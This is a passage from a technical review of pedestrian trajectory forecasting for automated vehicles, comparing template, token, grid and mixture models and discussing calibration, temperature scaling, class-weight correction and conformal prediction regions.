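| CoverNet | 64 to 2,206 paths of 6 s | None | Vehicles only: nuScenes and a private Singapore dataset | On nuScenes, one of the top five paths stayed within 2 m of the true path in 33% of cases |
| MultiPath | 16 or 64 paths of 6 s | Gaussian offset at each step | All road users around a recording car, not reported by type | ADE 1.25 m, against 1.41 m for a single Gaussian |
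| Social Anchors | 15 moves: 5 directions × 3 speeds | Gaussian offset for each move | Pedestrians in crowds (TrajNet++) | ADE 0.62 m, FDE 1.32 m over 4.8 s |
| TSC-Net | 225 goal cells, then a smaller grid at each step | Offset from the cell's centre | Pedestrians: Stanford Drone, ETH/UCY and inD | Best-of-20 FDE of 10.0 pixels on Stanford Drone |

### How much the correction adds

Phan-Minh and colleagues also trained their own version of MultiPath, which allows a comparison with the same number of templates. With 64 templates on the Singapore data, one of the top five paths stayed within 2 m of the true one in 27% of cases with offsets and 6% without. On nuScenes, this happened in 10% of cases with offsets and 8% without. A set of 64 templates guarantees only that some template lies within 8 m of each path used to build the set, so even the closest template may need a large correction.

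CoverNet overtook MultiPath by using more templates, with 1,937 of them raising the figure to 57% on the Singapore data. Larger template sets need a lot of data, though. With the million training examples in the Singapore data, results kept improving as the sets grew, but with the 32,186 in nuScenes, they levelled off at around 500 to 1,000 templates. The nine-move study had 1,850 training steps, so a pedestrian model trained on data of that size will probably need a small template set with coordinate corrections. The CoverNet results also exclude vehicles that never moved, so they don't test how well the approach separates waiting from setting off.

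In Chai and colleagues' results on the Stanford Drone Dataset, which mixes pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles on a campus, anchors improved the predicted distribution but made the single best guess slightly worse. The anchors were 64 straight paths and one stationary one. The log-likelihood was 3.52, compared with 3.06 for a single Gaussian. The most probable path missed by 28.3 pixels on average, compared with 26.1 for a straight-line forecast, and the closest of the top five paths missed by 17.5.

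For pedestrians alone, most of the improvement credited to anchors seems to come from rotating the scene. Kothari and colleagues compared their model with one that had offsets but no anchors. The anchors lowered the ADE from 0.68 m to 0.62 m and halved the share of forecasts in which the pedestrian collided with a neighbour, from 8.4% to 4.2%. But using these anchors requires rotating the scene at every step so that the pedestrian always faces the same way. An ordinary LSTM with the same rotation and interaction module, but no anchors, had the same ADE and FDE as the anchored model and a collision rate of 4.5%. The choice model may still be useful for its readable utilities, but its rules concern other pedestrians and include no term for a car.

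Hu and Cham's results on the Stanford Drone Dataset should be read with similar caution. With a 15 × 15 goal grid, their best-of-20 FDE was 10.0 pixels, compared with 14.7 for a single cell, where the offset alone must locate the goal. A 25 × 25 grid was worse than either, at 17.0, which they attribute to the difficulty of picking the right cell among so many. However, the single-cell model drew 20 random variations and took one goal from each. When the 15 × 15 model did the same, its error was 14.5 pixels, almost no better. The gain came from taking several cells per draw, which spreads the 20 guesses more widely and so tends to lower best-of-20 error.

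They also replaced cell classification with direct regression of coordinates, which involved a different encoder, and the FDE rose to 27.2 pixels. The encoder probably accounts for much of the increase, since the single-cell model also has to find the goal by regression and its FDE was 14.7 pixels.

### Paths as sequences of tokens

Motion-token models build a path from short pieces, much as a language model builds a sentence from words. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) describes the usual method. The developer cuts recorded paths into half-second segments, groups similar segments by k-means clustering, and keeps one representative of each group. These representatives form the vocabulary, and the developer labels each segment in the training data with the number of its nearest representative.

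A network then learns to predict the next number, z_t, from the scene x and the numbers before it:

P(z₁, …, z_T | x) = P(z₁ | x) × P(z₂ | z₁, x) × … × P(z_T | z₁, …, z_{T−1}, x).

To forecast, the model draws a token, converts it back into positions, updates the scene and repeats. The 2026 survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* credits MotionLM, a 2023 model, with introducing this approach to forecasting several road users jointly. Vocabulary sizes vary widely. *Poly-Autoregressive Prediction for Modeling Interactions* (2025) uses at most 169 tokens for cars, from 13 bins in each of two directions.

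With tokens, the developer doesn't need a template for the whole path of a pedestrian who starts late. Two tokens for standing still followed by four for walking describe someone who sets off after one second. As with repeated one-second moves, errors build up and the number of possible sequences grows with each step. With 3,000 tokens, there are about 7 × 10²⁰ sequences of six, so the planner has to estimate the risk from samples.

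In *TrajTok*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) built separate token vocabularies for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. For pedestrians, they divided the area reachable in half a second into 5 cm cells and kept about 3,000 of the 9,600. They also changed the training loss, because ordinary cross-entropy penalises a token 5 cm from the correct one as heavily as a token 2 m away. In their version, the correct token gets 90% of the target probability and the other tokens share 10%, with most of it going to those closest to the correct one.

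A fixed vocabulary still limits what a model can produce. Hwang, Om and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flow-ERD* that such a vocabulary merges slightly different motions into one token, while unrestricted continuous output can make a car slide sideways. Their model generates continuous movements and applies them through rules for each type of road user, which allow pedestrians, but not cars or bicycles, to move sideways. It ranked first for realism in Waymo's public competition for simulated traffic, where token models had long been among the strongest. The competition compares each simulation with the single future that happened, and its overall score combines all road users, so the result doesn't show which approach better predicts whether a pedestrian will step into the road.

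*MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) keeps the step-by-step structure but replaces each discrete token with 24 real numbers that describe 1.5 s of motion. On Argoverse 2, the closest of its six forecasts missed the final position by 1.17 m on average, about the same as the best earlier models. The paper doesn't report pedestrians separately, and none of the models in its main comparison uses discrete tokens. *AutoVLA-D* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, but for the automated car's own path. It finds that tokens are limited both by rounding error and by how hard they are to predict. A larger vocabulary reduces the rounding error but gives the network more tokens to choose among.

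### Results for pedestrians alone

*Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (Demmler, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) reports results for pedestrians separately. It works with the Motion Transformer, a model that starts from 64 typical endpoints for each type of road user and refines a path toward each. On Waymo's public dataset, the model's closest forecast missed pedestrians' positions after 8 s by 1.22 m on average, compared with 2.63 m for vehicles. Pedestrians cover less ground than vehicles, so the smaller error doesn't mean they are more predictable.

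The researchers then replaced the vehicle endpoints with ones that followed the lanes on the map and left the pedestrian endpoints unchanged. Mean average precision for pedestrians, which depends on both the accuracy of a model's forecasts and how well it ranks them, rose from 0.41 to 0.44, and to 0.46 with a mix of old and new vehicle endpoints. The error of the closest pedestrian forecast barely changed, so the difference was mainly in how the model scored its forecasts. Demmler and colleagues attribute this to the network that all road users share. They report no repeated training runs, so some of the difference may be chance. Even so, a developer who changes the vehicle endpoints should retest the forecasts for pedestrians.

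Regression without templates also does well on pedestrians. Chen and colleagues first predict a smooth reference path, then add a continuous correction for local reactions, scaled by a learned weight. On the pedestrian part of Argoverse 2, the model's most likely forecast had an ADE of 0.56 m and an FDE of 1.23 m, compared with 0.79 m and 1.78 m for constant velocity. A model doesn't need a finite set of templates to make a good single forecast, but these errors don't show whether it would give separate probabilities to waiting and crossing.

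### Choosing the templates

The developer can measure coverage before training a network. Using recorded paths that were not used to build the set, the developer measures each path's distance to the nearest template and counts how many distances exceed a chosen tolerance. In the kerb example, the tolerance should be well below 2 m, the width of the car's strip, because a template 2 m off could place a pedestrian inside the strip when they are actually clear of it.

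CoverNet builds its set of template paths to meet a chosen tolerance. It starts with 20,000 recorded paths and repeatedly adds to the set the one that is within the tolerance of the most paths not yet covered. Two paths are within the tolerance only if the gap between them never exceeds it at any moment. On nuScenes, a tolerance of 4 m required 415 templates and one of 2 m required 2,206. Pedestrians cover less ground than cars, which reduces the number of templates needed, but they can turn more freely and need a tighter tolerance, which increases it.

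Clustering by k-means puts most templates where the data is densest, so it may miss rare motions. Most pedestrians walk steadily, so a clustered set may have a dozen templates for walking straight and none for starting to run. Chai and colleagues found that k-means produced many near-duplicates when a few common motions dominated, and used evenly spaced templates for some datasets instead.

Even CoverNet's method can cover only recorded motions. Zhang and colleagues therefore mirror every path from left to right and add empty cells that have many occupied neighbours. They also delete occupied cells with few occupied neighbours, assuming that these contain tracking errors. Deleting them is a safety risk because a real lunge into the road is also rare and isolated. Developers should review the deleted paths and add templates by hand for dangerous moves, including a late start, a run and a turn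 back.

Vocabularies can also be too large. When Zhang and colleagues enlarged all three of their vocabularies, taking the pedestrian one from roughly 1,300 to 3,000 tokens, realism rose from 0.753 to 0.758. When they enlarged all three again, it fell to 0.755. Because they changed the vocabularies together and scored all road users together, these results don't establish the best size for pedestrians.

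Scaling templates to the current speed keeps the set small. For cars at a tolerance of 3 m, CoverNet needed 357 speed-dependent templates instead of 844 fixed ones, and the share of cases with a top-five path within 2 m rose from 23% to 33%. But scaling fails for someone standing at the kerb, as it does with the nine moves. A pedestrian model therefore needs fixed templates in metres for stationary people, and can use scaled ones for people who are walking.

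Waiting should probably have its own template. Hu and Cham found that their offsets stayed too close to the cell centres, so the predicted goals rarely reached the edges. They suspect this happened because many pedestrians never moved and so had an offset of zero. They suggest first predicting whether a person will move.

One sign of a gap in coverage is that allowing more guesses hardly reduces the error. On the Singapore data, going from 5 to 15 guesses lowered CoverNet's error only from 1.98 m to 1.93 m with 64 templates, but from 1.16 m to 0.84 m with 1,937. Another sign is that the set of templates fits the training paths much better than new ones. *AutoVLA-D* reports that this difference is larger for clustered vocabularies than for rule-based ones.

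Demmler and colleagues plotted error against the distance between a vehicle's true endpoint and the lanes used to generate its templates. Up to 1 m, the lane-based templates had errors about 20 cm lower than the original ones. Beyond 1.5 m their errors were higher, by a growing margin, because they didn't cover manoeuvres such as illegal U-turns. Such cases were rare, and the lane-based set still had a slightly lower average error in the final position, at 8 s (2.57 m against 2.63 m). The mixed set remained better than the original up to about 3 m.

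The equivalent plot for pedestrians would show error against distance to the nearest template, with separate curves for people who start moving from a standstill, run or turn back. The test data would have to include paths that no template covers, unlike the test data in the nine-move study.

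## Checking and correcting the probabilities

A model that scores waiting and crossing separately can still get both probabilities wrong. Networks are often overconfident after training, and developers sometimes shift the probabilities deliberately, for example by giving crossings extra weight during training. A developer can measure these errors on recorded encounters and correct many of them without retraining the network.

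### Calibration of an action label

To check a crossing probability, the developer sorts test pedestrians into bins by their forecast probability and finds the share in each bin who crossed. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average forecast, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of people in each bin:

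ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |share who crossed in bin b − average forecast in bin b|.

Suppose a model gives 600 people a 5% chance of stepping out, 300 people a 30% chance and 100 people an 80% chance. If 60, 90 and 60 of them step out, the observed shares are 10%, 30% and 60%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 5 percentage points. The model is overconfident, since its low probabilities are too low and its high ones too high. Its average forecast is 20% and 21% of the people step out, so comparing only the averages would not reveal the problem. Small bins add noise. With 100 people in a bin and a true rate of 30%, the observed share has a standard error of 4.6 points, so even a perfectly calibrated model will have an ECE above zero.

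Some researchers instead bin forecasts by the model's confidence in whichever answer it chose, and compare that confidence with the model's accuracy in each bin. This puts a 90% forecast of crossing in the same bin as a 90% forecast of waiting, so errors in one can cancel errors in the other. A planner needs the check based on the crossing probability.

Ashayer and colleagues report both versions of the ECE for their crossing classifier. On the first release of PSI, it was 0.050 when calculated from confidence and 0.360 when calculated from crossing probability, a difference they attribute partly to the unequal class sizes. But 0.360 can't be a calibration error as defined above, because the ECE cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the crossing probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Their Brier score was 0.093, which limits the ECE to 0.305.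 They may have compared the crossing probability with whether the model's answer was right. If so, a correct 5% forecast for someone who waits would count as an error of 95 percentage points. Because formulas may differ, it is worth checking them before comparing published ECEs.

### Calibration of a position

The developer checks position forecasts by measuring how often pedestrians end up inside regions of a given probability. The 95% region is the smallest area that holds 95% of the forecast's probability. If the forecasts are calibrated, pedestrians end up inside the 95% region 95% of the time and inside the 50% region half of the time.

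Kress, Jeske and colleagues (2021), in *Pose and Semantic Map Based Probabilistic Forecast of Vulnerable Road Users' Trajectories*, describe a way to check every level at once for a grid. They add up the probabilities of all cells that are at least as likely as the one where the pedestrian ended up:

C = Σ p(g), over all cells g with p(g) ≥ p(actual cell).

If C is 0.80, the pedestrian was inside the 95% region but outside the 50% region. They compare each level with the share of forecasts whose C was at or below that level. Their ECE is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of forecasts near each level and averaged over the future times.

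For a single Gaussian there is a formula,

C = 1 − exp(−d²/2), with d² = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ),

where d is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. One, two and three standard deviations therefore hold 39%, 86% and 99% of the probability, and the 95% region reaches out to 2.45. If the Gaussian is round with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, that region covers 1.7 m².

### Why calibration isn't enough

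A forecaster can be calibrated but useless. In the PIE test samples described earlier, 28% of pedestrians cross in front of the car, so a model that predicts a 28% chance of crossing for everyone is perfectly calibrated on those samples. But it gives a person striding toward the road the same probability as a person waiting for a bus. Calibrated position forecasts can be just as uninformative if their regions are large enough.

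Calibration must be read together with sharpness, the area needed to hold a stated share of the probability. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb might have a 70% chance of waiting there and a 30% chance of being 4.0 m out, with a spread of 0.3 m around each outcome. Two discs, one around each outcome, hold 95% of the probability in a total of 3.3 m². A single disc centred on the kerb needs a radius of about 4.3 m to hold as much, and covers 58 m². A planner that had to avoid the whole of this larger disc would lose the use of most of the road with no gain in safety.

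Kress and colleagues found that very small networks can be well calibrated but can't make sharp forecasts, because they don't learn the movements precisely. A developer who picks the model with the lowest ECE may therefore pick one that has learned little. Log-likelihood depends on both calibration and sharpness, so it is the better measure for ranking models. The ECE and the area then help explain why one model scored better.

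### A Gaussian and a grid on the same pedestrians

Kress and colleagues compared the two forms of output using 2,351 pedestrian tracks that a research car recorded in Aschaffenburg, Germany, over four years. About a fifth of the tracks, all from places not used in training, formed the test set. The models received one second of history, including the 3D positions of 13 body joints, and forecast the pedestrian's position at five moments from 0.44 to 2.52 s ahead. One model output a single Gaussian for each moment, and the other output a grid of 67 × 67 cells, each 0.35 m wide. The researchers also trained a version of the grid model with cells half as wide.

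| | Gaussian | Grid, 0.35 m cells | Grid, 0.175 m cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all pedestrians | 3.4% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| ECE, waiting | 8.2% | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| ECE, starting | 3.3% | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| ECE, walking | 3.2% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| ECE, stopping | 4.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| Area of 95% region per second of horizon | 2.35 m² | 3.03 m² | 2.81 m² |

The Gaussian was sharper overall, and better calibrated than the coarse grid. With smaller cells, the grid was no longer worse calibrated, but it was still less sharp. Coarse cells hurt calibration most at short horizons. At 1.4 m/s, a person covers 0.62 m in 0.44 s, which is less than two cells, and a forecast that occupies only a few cells can't have a region holding exactly 50% of the probability. Halving the cell width raised the training time per batch from 7.1 to 18.6 ms and the memory from 1.8 to 5.0 GB, but a forecast still took 1.1 ms.

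The grid's clearest advantage is for people who are waiting. Kress and colleagues explain that a single Gaussian can't represent the small chance that someone standing still will set off. In the kerb example, the best single Gaussian is centred 1.2 m into the road, where nobody will be. Along the line across the road, its regions contain no one at levels below about 48%, everyone who waits at levels from there to about 87%, and everybody above that. Changing the width only changes the levels at which these jumps occur. A mixture of two Gaussians would avoid the problem, but the comparison didn't include one.

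For starting and stopping, the Gaussian was better calibrated than the fine grid, and its regions were smaller too. A car most needs to anticipate these changes of movement, so the result is a reason not to choose a grid by default. But the result is less certain than it appears in the table, because the test set has only about 470 tracks, with fewer for each type of movement, and the paper gives no margins of error. Annotators also assigned the movement types from recordings, so a label such as "starting" may partly reflect what the person did next. If a model correctly gives everyone at a kerb a 30% chance of stepping out, its forecasts will look too low when checked only against the people who did.

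Body posture affected calibration more than the choice of output did. Without it, the ECE rose from 3.4% to 4.9% for the Gaussian and from 4.5% to 7.1% for the coarse grid. Posture shows which way a person is facing, and the grid model that used it predicted that if a waiting pedestrian started walking, it would most likely be toward the road. A map is also easy to add to a grid model, and adding one cut the probability forecast for walls and other fixed obstacles at 2.52 s from 1.6% to 0.7%.

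### DRF-Net and forecasts over ten seconds

DRF-Net, Jain and colleagues' grid model, forecasts up to 10 s ahead. It starts with nearly all the probability in the pedestrian's current cell and updates the grid 50 times, once for every 0.2 s of the forecast.

By the laws of probability, the chance of being in cell x at time t is a sum over all the cells the person could have come from:

p_t(x) = Σ_x′ P(x | x′) × p_{t−1}(x′).

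The grid covers 52 m by 72 m in half-metre cells, or 14,976 cells, so each update would involve some 224 million pairs. DRF-Net replaces the sum with one multiplier per cell:

log p_t(x) = log p_{t−1}(x) + log ψ_t(x) − log Z_t.

A small network computes the multipliers ψ_t from the previous grid and scene features such as crosswalks, traffic lights and other road users. Z_t rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. The model doesn't need to draw samples, but it outputs a separate distribution for each moment. As with separate mixtures for each step, a planner can't tell which probabilities at different times belong to the same path.

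The test set contained 71,656 of the 481,927 tracks. DRF-Net's average negative log-likelihood was 2.37, compared with 3.01 for the best mixture, which had four Gaussians. Most of the difference comes from using a grid at all, as the earlier result for independent cell probabilities showed. On tracks from the car's own detector, DRF-Net's advantage over the mixture fell from 0.64 to 0.23.

The researchers scored each model by the probability it gave to the half-metre cell that contained the pedestrian. They estimated the mixture's probability in each cell from nine points. This puts both forms on one scale, but it ignores the mixture's precision within a cell, and nine points 17 cm apart can give a poor estimate for a very narrow Gaussian. The comparison may also understate what mixtures can do. A version with eight Gaussians can represent anything that four can, but it scored worse, at 3.43,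 which suggests poor training rather than a limit of mixtures.

DRF-Net's advantage also looks smaller on a measure closer to what a car needs. When a pedestrian was on the road or a crosswalk, DRF-Net assigned an average of 85.4% of its probability there, compared with 84.1% for the four-part mixture.

To measure calibration, Jain and colleagues treated each model as a classifier over cells and compared its confidence with its accuracy. DRF-Net had the lowest calibration error. The researchers suggest correcting the models' overconfidence after training but didn't test a correction. Their metric doesn't measure how often pedestrians end up inside the 95% region, so it can't be compared with the percentages from Aschaffenburg.

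### Comparisons from 2026

Mixture models have improved a lot since both studies. *DD-MDN* (Hetzel, Turacan and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group as the Aschaffenburg study, uses a small diffusion network to produce a mixture of Gaussians for each future moment. It scores reliability by comparing the probability assigned to a region with how often the pedestrian was actually inside it, with 100% for perfect agreement. On the Stanford Drone Dataset, DD-MDN averaged 94.3%, compared with 87.6% for MoFlow, one of the most accurate recent models. On inD, a set of drone recordings of German intersections, it averaged 98.3%, compared with 89.2% for the best rival. Models built for best-of-20 accuracy tended to be overconfident. DD-MDN was better calibrated and still matched their best-of-20 accuracy, with errors of 0.19 m ADE and 0.31 m FDE on ETH/UCY.

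Ordinary mixtures were also reliable with enough data. On three datasets with at least 40,000 samples in each split, replacing the diffusion network with plain linear layers gave average reliabilities of 92.4% to 97.9%, compared with 93.6% to 99.2% for the full model. The overconfidence of older mixtures is therefore less likely to be inherent in using a mixture. But Hetzel and colleagues don't report region areas, and they note that their forecasts can be too broad in crowded scenes.

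Hetzel's group also disagrees with Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues about the training loss. Hetzel's group relies on the negative log-likelihood to produce calibrated spreads, while Cheraghi Pouria's group blames it for unreliable ones. Both positions are defensible. The true distribution gives the best expected log-likelihood, so a flexible enough model with enough data should approach it. But a single Gaussian can't match a distribution with two separate outcomes, and a network trained on a few hundred tracks can memorise them and learn spreads that are too small for new tracks.

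The most recent comparison for grids, *Probabilistic Pedestrian Forecasts from a Handheld Phone* (Safaei, 2026), tests a small network with 0.2 m cells and a 4.8 s horizon against a constant-velocity forecast with a Gaussian spread fitted to training data. The grid did much better on the Stanford Drone Dataset. Its negative log-likelihood at 4.8 s was 2.17, compared with 3.68 for the constant-velocity forecast, and its 90% regions contained the true position 93% of the time while covering 23 m² instead of 57 m².

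Safaei then tested both forecasters on seven new phone videos, having fixed the analysis in advance. The grid's 90% regions held the pedestrian only 86% of the time at 1.2 s and 76% at 4.8 s. Its lead in log-likelihood was 0.17 at 1.2 s and 0.47 at 4.8 s. But the Gaussian's widths came from other datasets, so Safaei recalibrated both forecasters on five separate phone videos and allowed the constant-velocity forecast two widths instead of one. The grid's lead fell to 0.14 at 1.2 s and 0.04 at 2.4 s, and at 4.8 s it was slightly behind. The differences at 2.4 s and 4.8 s were not statistically significant.

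The phone study has clear weaknesses as evidence about cars. It has no independent record of where people were, so it scores forecasts against the tracker's own later measurements. Much of its data also comes from one video filmed largely on escalators. It still shows buyers that when only one of the models being compared has suitable widths, the result may reflect the widths rather than other differences between the models. Neither 2026 study tests a grid against a modern mixture on the same tracks, so the old question of which forecasts better remains open.

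### Temperature scaling and smoothing

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. A classifier computes a score z for each option before turning the scores into probabilities, and the developer divides every score by one number T:

p(i) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

Temperature scaling corrects the probabilities by dividing the model's log-odds by a number T. A value above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The developer chooses the T that gives the best log-likelihood on recordings not used for training. With T = 2, a crossing probability of 5% becomes 19% and one of 80% becomes 67%. The correction doesn't change how the model ranks pedestrians by their probability of crossing, so it can't help the model tell crossers from non-crossers.

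On the larger second release of PSI, temperature scaling lowered the negative log-likelihood of Ashayer and colleagues' classifier from 0.753 to 0.562. Their published precision and recall imply that about 60% of those test examples are crossings, so always predicting a 60% chance of crossing would score about 0.67. The uncorrected probabilities scored worse than that constant prediction, even though the classifier's ranking of pedestrians was useful. On the first release, the correction made the score slightly worse, from 0.320 to 0.333.

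A single value of T can't correct every pattern of error. In the example with three bins, T would have to be 1.3 to correct the 5% forecasts and 3.4 to correct the 80% forecasts, and either value would make the 30% forecasts wrong, though they were already right. Isotonic regression can handle such cases because it fits a corrected probability at each forecast level while keeping the forecasts in order, but it needs more data.

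Temperature scaling has a further problem on grids because it ignores which cells are neighbours. Suppose a forecast puts 90% in one cell of a 67 × 67 grid and spreads the rest evenly over the other 4,488. Scaling with T = 1.2 lowers the main cell to 61% and spreads the other 39% over a square more than 23 m wide. A real forecast gives distant cells less probability than this, but the correction still raises their share.

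Spatial label smoothing avoids this by spreading the training target over nearby cells with a narrow Gaussian, instead of placing it all on the cell the pedestrian occupied. Kress and colleagues used standard deviations of about half a cell, which leaves roughly 52% to 66% of the target on the true cell and puts most of the rest on the four cells that share a side with it. On their validation data, the coarse grid's ECE was 8.6% without correction, 6.4% with a separate temperature for each horizon and 4.6% with spatial smoothing. They tuned both corrections on the same data, which makes these results look better than they should, but the smoothed model's ECE on the test set was almost the same, at 4.5%.

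Smoothing can also spread the probability too widely. Safaei's grid used a smoothing width of 0.3 m and blended in some of the constant-velocity forecast. On the Stanford Drone Dataset, its 50% regions contained the pedestrian 88% of the time at 1.2 s, so they were much too large. Without the blend, its 90% regions were too small at 4.8 s, containing the pedestrian 86% of the time. A developer should therefore check short and long horizons separately.

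For continuous mixtures, Xue and colleagues multiply the predicted covariances by a factor for each future time step. They fit the factors on a separate 10% of the data, with a penalty that keeps them close to 1. This can correct predicted regions that are too small or too large, but it doesn't change the mixture weights. It therefore can't correct a model that gives the pedestrian at the kerb a 10% chance of crossing when the true figure is 30%.

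### Undoing class weights

If a crossing classifier such as ADAPT gives each crossing weight w₁ in training and every other example w₀, a well-trained network doesn't output the true probability p but

q = w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p)).

The odds, meaning the probability of crossing divided by the probability of not crossing, are too high by a factor of w₁/w₀. The developer can recover the true probability by dividing them by the same factor:

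p/(1 − p) = (w₀/w₁) × q/(1 − q).

With the weights of 2 and 0.67 from the earlier ADAPT example, the factor is 3. A pedestrian with a true 30% chance of crossing gets an output of 56%, and an output of 50% means a true chance of 25%. If a developer shows the network crossings more often instead of weighting them, the same correction works with the ratio of the sampling rates as the factor. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it always leaves 50% at 50%.

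The corrected probability is still only right for streets where the same share of people cross as in the dataset. Suppose 28% of the people in the training data cross but only 5% of those the car meets do. Multiplying the odds by a further (0.05/0.95)/(0.28/0.72), or 0.135, corrects for this and turns a 30% forecast into 5.5%. This assumes that crossers look the same in both places, and that non-crossers do too. The formulas also assume that the network learned its weighted target well, so the developer should draw a new reliability diagram after applying them.

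### Evidential outputs

A forecast of 30% can mean that the model has seen many similar pedestrians and three in ten stepped out, or that it has seen nothing similar. Evidential networks try to separate these cases. For each of K actions, the network outputs an amount of evidence e_i, which can't be negative, and the forecast follows from

p(i) = (e_i + 1)/S and uncertainty = K/S, where S = Σ_j (e_j + 1).

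Evidence of 5 for crossing and 13 for waiting gives a crossing probability of 30% and an uncertainty of 0.1. Evidence of 0.2 and 1.8 also gives 30%, but with an uncertainty of 0.5. With no evidence, the probabilities are equal and the uncertainty is 1. TrEP, the small crossing classifier that Vinkestijn and You combined with a vision-language model, is a transformer of this kind.

The training data has no labels for how much evidence the network should assign to a scene. The network learns the amount indirectly, from the loss, and can assign a lot of evidence even to a scene unlike any in the training data. Developers should test whether its predictions are wrong more often when its uncertainty is high.

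Ashayer and colleagues ran this kind of test on a different warning signal, the distance between the network's features for a pedestrian and those for the training examples. Dropping the 20% of cases with the largest distances raised accuracy from 89% to 94% on the first release of PSI and from 71% to 75% on the second. A car's software must still forecast every pedestrian, but it can switch to a more cautious forecast in these cases.

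### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns any forecaster's output into regions with a guaranteed hit rate, whether or not its own probabilities are right. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) sets out the usual recipe. The developer takes n recorded cases that played no part in training and gives each a score for how badly the forecast missed, such as the distance in metres. For a hit rate of 1 − α, the developer sorts the scores and takes number

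k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

counting from the smallest. That score becomes the radius of the region around each new forecast. With 99 cases and a target of 95%, it is the 95th smallest miss.

The argument assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the n old scores and the new one is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. A 95% region requires at least 19 cases, and a 99.9% region requires at least 999.

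The forecaster still determines how useful the region is. If it predicts the single point "waits" for everyone at the kerb, the 95% region is the disc of 58 m² described above. If it outputs a good mixture and the score is the negative log-likelihood, the region is close to the two small discs. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues similarly object that correcting regions after training doesn't improve the underlying forecast. They also point out that many pedestrian datasets are too small to spare a separate calibration set.

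The guarantee holds on average over all the cases the car might meet, not for each kind of scene. If 5% of pedestrians step out unexpectedly, regions that miss all of them but contain everyone else still meet a 95% guarantee. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which uses conformal regions to control a robot, states this limit and adds that its guarantee covers only the listed objects and times, not the moments in between. If each of twelve future steps has its own 95% region, the chance that the pedestrian stays inside all twelve could be as low as 40%. Developers can avoid this by scoring each recorded track by its largest error across all the steps, which makes the regions larger.

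The guarantee also averages over the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With 1,000 cases and a 90% target, the regions' true hit rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, and it falls below 90% for nearly half of them. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested this on vehicle tracks from nuScenes. The standard method reached 90% on average but failed the stricter requirement that nine in ten calibration sets reach that rate. Methods that meet the stricter requirement generally do so by enlarging the regions.

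### When the streets or the car change

Recordings from one city are not exchangeable with encounters in another. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues measured how much calibration worsens in a new scene. For a recent Gaussian predictor trained with the usual loss, the average gap between stated and observed coverage was 11 percentage points when training and test data came from the same scene, and 20 when the test scene was new. Their own loss, which pushes the distances d² toward the distribution they should follow, reduced these gaps to 6 and 15 points, but calibration was still worse in new scenes.

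*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its model, trained on four ETH/UCY scenes and tested on the fifth, reaches an average coverage of 90.9% for a target of 90%. However, half of the new scene's data was used for conformal calibration, so the calibration and test data came from the same scene. The result supports collecting local tracks and recalibrating before a launch in a new city, but provides little evidence about coverage without local data. In another test, with calibration on slow vehicles and testing on fast ones, coverage rises to 99.8%, but the fast vehicles were easier to predict. Coverage could fall dangerously low if the new cases were harder, for example if a car calibrated on steady walkers were deployed outside a school.

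If the developer knows how the mix of situations will change, it can help to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new streets. This works when the new city has more children or narrower pavements but people in the same situation behave the same way. It fails if they behave differently, for instance if pedestrians there expect cars to stop.

*When Environments Shift* (2026) instead enlarges the regions to allow for any change up to an assumed size. For example, if no event is more than 3 percentage points more or less likely on the new streets, a region calibrated to 98% on the old ones will still hold at least 95%. The guarantee depends on the change staying within the assumed limit, and data from the old streets can't confirm that it will.

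The car can also cause the change. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes how a planner that uses conformal regions drives differently from the planner used to collect the calibration data. People react to the new driving, so the old scores no longer apply. If larger regions make the car hang back, for example, more pedestrians may step out in front of it. The paper proposes driving with the current regions, collecting new tracks, recalibrating, and repeating these steps, smoothing each update, until the regions settle. To protect real pedestrians, the early rounds would have to take place in simulation or at low speed, because the guarantee doesn't hold while the regions are still changing.

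## Explaining why a forecast came out as it did

A well-calibrated model may assign one pedestrian a 30% chance of stepping out and the person beside them 5%, with no explanation for the difference. Developers who promise an explanation usually call their model interpretable, a word that covers three separate properties.

A readable output, such as "step out, 0.3", is one that people can understand without knowing how the model works. Meaningful parameters are numbers inside the model with a stated interpretation, such as how strongly an approaching car favours slowing down. A faithful explanation correctly describes what made this model produce this forecast. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which is about language models, proposes testing whether people who see the explanation predict the model's output on similar inputs better than people who don't.

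An engineer trying to fix a forecast that missed a pedestrian crossing needs a faithful explanation, because a false one leads to the wrong repair. A crash investigator first needs the readable output the car recorded at the time, and then a faithful explanation for that exact version of the software. A regulator mostly judges many forecasts at once, and readable outputs and recorded outcomes are enough for that. But if a manufacturer cites an explanation as evidence of safety, the regulator should ask for proof that it is faithful. Meaningful parameters would help all three, if their stated meanings are correct.

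### From a coefficient to a change in probability

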